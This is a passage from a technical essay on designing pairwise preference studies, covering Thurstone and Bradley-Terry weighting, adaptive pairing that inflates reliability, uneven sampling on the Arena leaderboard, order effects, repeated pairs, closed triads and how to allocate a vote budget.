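All these calculations assume that showing people more answers doesn't change how good each one seems, but attraction and compromise effects show that it can. Even a modest effect can make an estimated correlation badly wrong. In the example with r at 0.8, B should win 43% of three-way choices. Suppose that seeing two similar answers makes their shared style seem more normal, so that B's share drops to 38%. The formula would then give a correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.8.

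Sometimes the problem is visible in the data. Suppose A beats B in 50% of paired comparisons but wins 55% of choices when people also see a truncated copy of A. The formula for rankings then gives the order "copy, then A, then B" a share of 50% − 55% = −5%. No set of averages, dispersions and correlations can produce a negative share, so the third answer must have changed how people judged the other two. Smaller context effects would leave all the shares positive and go unnoticed.

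Sets of three are the safest way to study correlations because they provide information that pairs lack and require less reading than larger sets. A researcher can also have one group of people choose among the three answers while other groups compare them in pairs. For ranking models, where the aim is to get many comparisons from each reader, sets of four or five short answers may be worth the risk. Long answers are easier to judge carefully in pairs, and asking whether each answer is acceptable adds an anchor without more reading.

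## Choosing, ordering and repeating comparisons

After settling the question and the answer format, researchers have to decide which pairs to show, in what order, and which to show twice. Even ten models make 45 pairs, so few studies can collect many judgments of every pair.

### Close pairs and connected networks

A vote between closely matched items gives more information about the scale than a vote with a nearly certain result, which is why Thurstone gave lopsided results less weight. If a share p of people prefer A, the formula is

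weight = φ(x)² / (p(1 − p))

Here x is the normal deviate of p, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. In the Bradley–Terry model the weight is simply p(1 − p). Relative to an even split, the weights are:

| Share who prefer A | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 67% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 76% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.04 |

A study that uses only close pairs, however, provides almost no information about which items are ambiguous, because two items with the same scale value split the votes evenly whatever their dispersions. Estimating dispersions requires some pairs with moderate gaps in scale value.

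The pairs must also link all the items. Suppose people compare five models with one another and five others with one another, but never compare across the groups. Adding 100 points to the score of every model in the second group wouldn't change the predictions for any of the comparisons people made, so the votes can't show which group is better. Comparing one pair across the groups solves this in principle, but any error in that comparison shifts one whole group relative to the other.

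Connecting n items takes only n − 1 pairs. But these pairs form no loops, so the Bradley–Terry model can match any share of people who prefer each item in a pair, even if its assumptions are wrong. Each additional pair closes a loop and provides one check on those assumptions. Comparing ten AI models in all 45 pairs gives 36 checks.

Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated six ways of choosing pairs from 8, 16 or 32 sounds. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairing. A Bayesian method, which picks the pairs likely to reduce uncertainty most, generally gave the most accurate scores. Webb and Picinali's own method, which favours pairs with similar scores but links every item in each round, gave the most accurate rankings. When judgments were very noisy, both this method and a Swiss tournament, which matches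 items with similar records, could beat the Bayesian method. But every simulated sound had a fixed position on a single scale, so the simulations show which method finds such a scale fastest and provide little evidence about items whose results depend on the opponent.

### How adaptive pairing inflated reliability

Exam researchers in Britain found a hidden drawback to choosing close pairs as the results come in. In adaptive comparative judgement, software pairs each piece of student work with another of similar estimated quality. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 design portfolios, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs. After four rounds of a Swiss tournament, the software looked for pairs in which one portfolio had odds of about 2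 to 1 of being judged better.

The trial's reported reliability was 0.95 out of a possible 1. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the scores)

The standard deviation of the scores was 4.45 times the typical standard error, and 1 − 1/4.45² is 0.95.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this statistic, which can exceed 0.8 even when the data are random. Suppose every judge tosses a coin. After four Swiss rounds, about one portfolio in sixteen has won every time by luck. The software then pairs it with other lucky winners, and it wins about half of those comparisons. A strong portfolio would do the same against equally strong opponents, so the lucky portfolio's score stays high.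 With random pairing, it would face average portfolios and lose about half the time, which would bring its score down. Adaptive pairing preserves the early luck, and the formula counts it as real variation.

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes how Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then tested the method on 150 exam essays. One group of examiners judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs. The adaptive group's apparent reliability was 0.97, but it fell to 0.84 when Bramley and Vitello corrected it using a subset of essays that examiners had compared in every possible pair. Random pairing gave a reliability of 0.72, yet its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures.

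Alastair Pollitt, who developed adaptive comparative judgement, defended it with simulations based on the spread of quality estimated in earlier adaptive studies. Bramley and Vitello called this circular, because adaptive pairing could have inflated those estimates too.

Comparing scores from two separate panels can provide a more direct check of reliability. If each panel's scores have a reliability of 0.95, the two sets should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell reports that scores from two panels judging International Baccalaureate essays correlated at only 0.64, although the reliability statistic was 0.95. The statistic can also be only slightly inflated. In two mathematics studies it was around 0.9, and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

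Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who worked on the software, confirmed the problem in 2018 by simulating 100 items over 40 rounds. The bias was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing items at least 1.5 log-odds units apart, and running at least 15 rounds at that gap before trusting the statistic. According to Kimbell, Bramley accepted this solution but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile.

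His doubt seems reasonable. At a gap of 1.5, the expected split is 82 to 18, and a judgment carries 60% as much information as one on an even pair. With the spread of quality that Bramley considered realistic, random pairs would average about 50%. The safer version of adaptive pairing therefore yields at most about a fifth more information per judgment than random pairing.

### Uneven sampling on Arena

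The same inflation is probably small in Arena's overall scores, because it arises when chance dominates the early results. A score has a standard error of about 90 Arena points after 15 judgments against equally strong opponents, but about 11 points after the 1,000 votes that Arena requires. Bakshi and colleagues also point out that choosing pairs based on earlier votes doesn't invalidate the usual method of fitting scores. Rankings for narrow topics with few votes are more susceptible to inflation.

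Some models also appear in comparisons far more often than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million battles and found daily sampling rates of up to 34% for models from OpenAI or Google, ten times the highest rate for providers such as Allen AI. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a model with a tenth as many votes as another has a margin of error about three times as wide, but no bias. If Bradley–Terry is wrong, scores also depend on which opponents each model faced, as they did for the response that divided readers.

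Retiring models can make this worse by removing the opponents that older and newer models share. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Private testing is the closest parallel to the exam researchers' problem. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that some providers could test many variants and publish only the best score. As in adaptive pairing, this selection makes chance differences look like differences in quality. If 27 equally good variants each had a standard error of 11 points, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

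Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. They had asked Arena's operators about uneven sampling in November 2024, and the operators promised a consistent sampling rate in a policy published the next month. Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued. They recommend that Arena return to a method its own researchers had proposed, which favours pairs with few votes or uncertain results.

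### Balanced orders and reversed pairs

In 1934 R. T. Ross published orders for presenting pairs that balance each item's position and keep pairs that share an item apart. For five responses, one such order is:

A–B, E–C, D–A, C–B, D–E, A–C, B–D, E–A, C–D, B–E

Each response comes first twice and second twice, and none appears in two consecutive pairs, which should weaken carry-over. But if every judge followed this list, they would all compare A with B while fresh and B with E when tired. The experimenter can avoid this by randomly reassigning the letters to the responses for each judge.

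Randomising the order averages out a constant preference for one position. An experimenter who records the positions can also estimate the average preference from the votes, as Arena does with its added term. But in that average, a judge who favours the left would cancel out one who favours the right. Showing each judge the same pair in both orders can reveal these differences between judges, because the quality gap is the same both times.

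Judges sometimes change their minds even when the order stays the same, so a changed choice doesn't by itself show a bias. In the earlier example of the time-order error, essay A won 80% of comparisons when it came first and 71% when it came second. If a judge's two answers are independent, reversing the pair changes the choice 37% of the time, and repeating it in the same order changes the choice almost as often. The bias shows in the direction of the changes. In 23% of reversed pairs, the judge picks whichever essay comes first both times, and in 14%, whichever comes second. This nine-point difference equals the difference between 80% and 71%.

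*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment that separates noise from order bias in an AI judge, which decided whether pairs of research hypotheses were equivalent. The experimenters set the judge's temperature to 0 to minimise randomness. Repeating 180 pairs with the hypotheses in the same order changed no decisions, while swapping the hypotheses changed five, so those five changes can be attributed to order. Human judges are less repeatable, so a study of people needs repeats in both the same order and the reverse order to tell noise from bias.

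### Repeated pairs

The earlier formula for repeat rates also works backwards. Someone who repeats their choice with probability m picks their favourite on any one occasion with probability

p = (1 + √(2m − 1)) / 2

If people give the same answer 90% of the time when a comparison is repeated, this implies that they pick their favourite 95% of the time. If their answers match only 60% of the time, the figure is 72%. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so the repeat should come well after the original.

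In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each annotator saw three of their pairs again at least 12 items later, with the responses in reversed order. Across the 24 repeats, annotators gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 19 times for meaning and 18 times for form. No rating changed by more than one point.

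By contrast, two different annotators' overall ratings were within one point 78% of the time. If annotators agreed with themselves no better than that, the chance of all 24 repeats falling within one point would be less than 1%. This suggests that the annotators differed in lasting ways, perhaps in how they used the scale, though some may have remembered their first ratings. The study doesn't measure consistency of preference, because annotators weren't asked which response was better. Every repeat also reversed the order of the responses, so order effects can't be separated from noise.

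Qiu and colleagues also included pairs of identical responses to check attention. Annotators gave these the highest similarity rating in 46 of 48 judgments. In a preference study with forced choices, identical pairs could measure position bias directly, since people would have no other reason to favour one side. However, many would notice that the responses were identical.

Repeating a comparison uses a judgment that could have covered a new pair. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five people compared texts written to rebut a claim. For each claim, 130 texts made 8,385 possible pairs, and each person judged 170 that no one else judged. This covered about 10% of the pairs, but the researchers couldn't measure agreement on individual choices. Instead, they found that 83% to 89% of each person's choices fitted a ranking derived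 from those same choices. These percentages are hard to interpret because each person saw each text only two or three times on average, and even random choices would partly fit a ranking built from them.

### Closed triads

Repeating a comparison checks whether a judge is consistent. A closed triad checks the scale by having people compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, so that the third result can be checked against the other two. As in Xing's test, the log-odds of preferring A over B, B over C, and C over A should sum to zero. With n votes on each of three closely matched pairs, the sum has a standard error of about √(12/n), or 0.35 for 100 votes per pair. This is why the earlier three-response example, with a sum of 0.63, needed about 260 votes per pair.

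A researcher can close many triads by comparing every pair. MultiPref, which assigned its pairings at random, compares answers from six models in every possible pairing, with about 500 comparisons per pairing. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison, so researchers can also measure how much people disagree about the same answers. Bakshi and colleagues also used closed triads when they checked direct votes between two models on Arena against the models' results with shared opponents, since each shared opponent closes a triad.

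### Testing the whole scale

Mosteller's test checks all the loops together, but it uses the same votes to fit the scale and to judge it. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, split each pair's votes in half. They fit the scores to the first half and use them to predict the second. If the scores give item i a probability F of winning, and it wins Z of the k votes in the second half, the pair contributes

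Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) + F² − 2FZ/k

On average, the formula gives the squared difference between the true probability and F. For example, if F is 60% and the item wins 70 votes out of 100, the simple squared error is 0.0100. The formula gives 0.0079 because it subtracts the error expected from chance. Makur and Singh sum these values over all pairs. They then simulate votes from models that fit, and reject the scale if the sum exceeds 95% of the simulated sums.

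When each pair of n models gets k votes, the smallest misfit that a test can reliably detect provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Halving this threshold for the same set of models therefore takes four times as many votes per pair. Testing twice as many models to the same precision takes about twice as many votes in total.

A standard chi-square calculation gives a rough idea of how many votes are needed, which the theorem doesn't specify. Suppose ten models are closely matched, and the true win rates typically differ from the best-fitting predictions by five percentage points. About 2,600 votes, spread over all pairs, would give an 80% chance of detecting this misfit. A typical misfit of two points would take more than 16,000. Makur and Singh's test needs more votes than these estimates, because it uses half of them only to fit the scores.

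Makur and Singh applied their test to the most frequently compared models on Arena, splitting the votes at random many times. The test rejected a single scale in about 10% of the splits for small groups of models and about 60% for 21 models. They suggest that a single scale works well for groups of about nine. However, nine models make only 36 pairs, while 21 make 210, so the test may have rejected the smaller groups less often partly because it had less data. Makur and Singh also kept the two presentation orders separate, so a preference for one side would count as misfit too.

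### A budget of 1,000 judgments

Suppose a researcher can collect 1,000 judgments comparing ten closely matched models, and judges must always choose a winner. The table shows three ways to allocate them. A result is detectable if the study has an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. The side effect is the difference between a model's win rate when its output appears on the left and when it appears on the right.

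| Allocation | Smallest detectable lead | What else it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single judgments, about 22 per pair | 63–37 | A side effect of 9 points; a typical misfit of 8 points |
| 600 single judgments, 200 repeats in the same order and 200 reversed | 67–33 | The repeat rate to within about 7 points; a side effect of 11 points from the reversed pairs alone |
| 260 judgments of one important pair, 740 spread over the rest | 59–41 for that pair, 65–35 for others | A side effect and misfit, slightly less precisely than in the first plan |

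The leads in the first two rows rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which combines direct and indirect results. Without it, the 22 direct votes on a pair would be enough to reliably detect only a lead of about 80–20 or larger. They are also far too few to test any single triad.

The second plan uses 400 judgments for checks, which raises the smallest detectable lead only from 63% to 67%. That seems worthwhile for learning how consistent the judges are. The reversed pairs are harder to justify if the researcher only wants to know the average effect of side, because 1,000 single judgments in random order measure it better. However, reversed pairs can detect smaller effects with the same number of judgments. If about a third of choices change, 400 judgments in 200 reversed pairs can detect an 11-point effect, while 400 single judgments can detect only one of about 14 points.

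The third plan suits a developer who must decide whether a new model is better than its predecessor. Bakshi and colleagues simulated that decision from their Arena model and found these typical errors in the estimated win rate:

| Votes | New version against the old one | New version against unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
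| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

The third plan's 260 direct votes reduce the error to 3 points. The indirect estimate takes about 1,000 votes to match that and then barely improves, because of the extra decisiveness of votes between related models. The simulation also understates the indirect estimate's error, since it treats every other model's score as known exactly.

These figures count only votes with a winner. On Arena, voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, so a developer who allows ties would need about 460 votes to get 260 with a winner.
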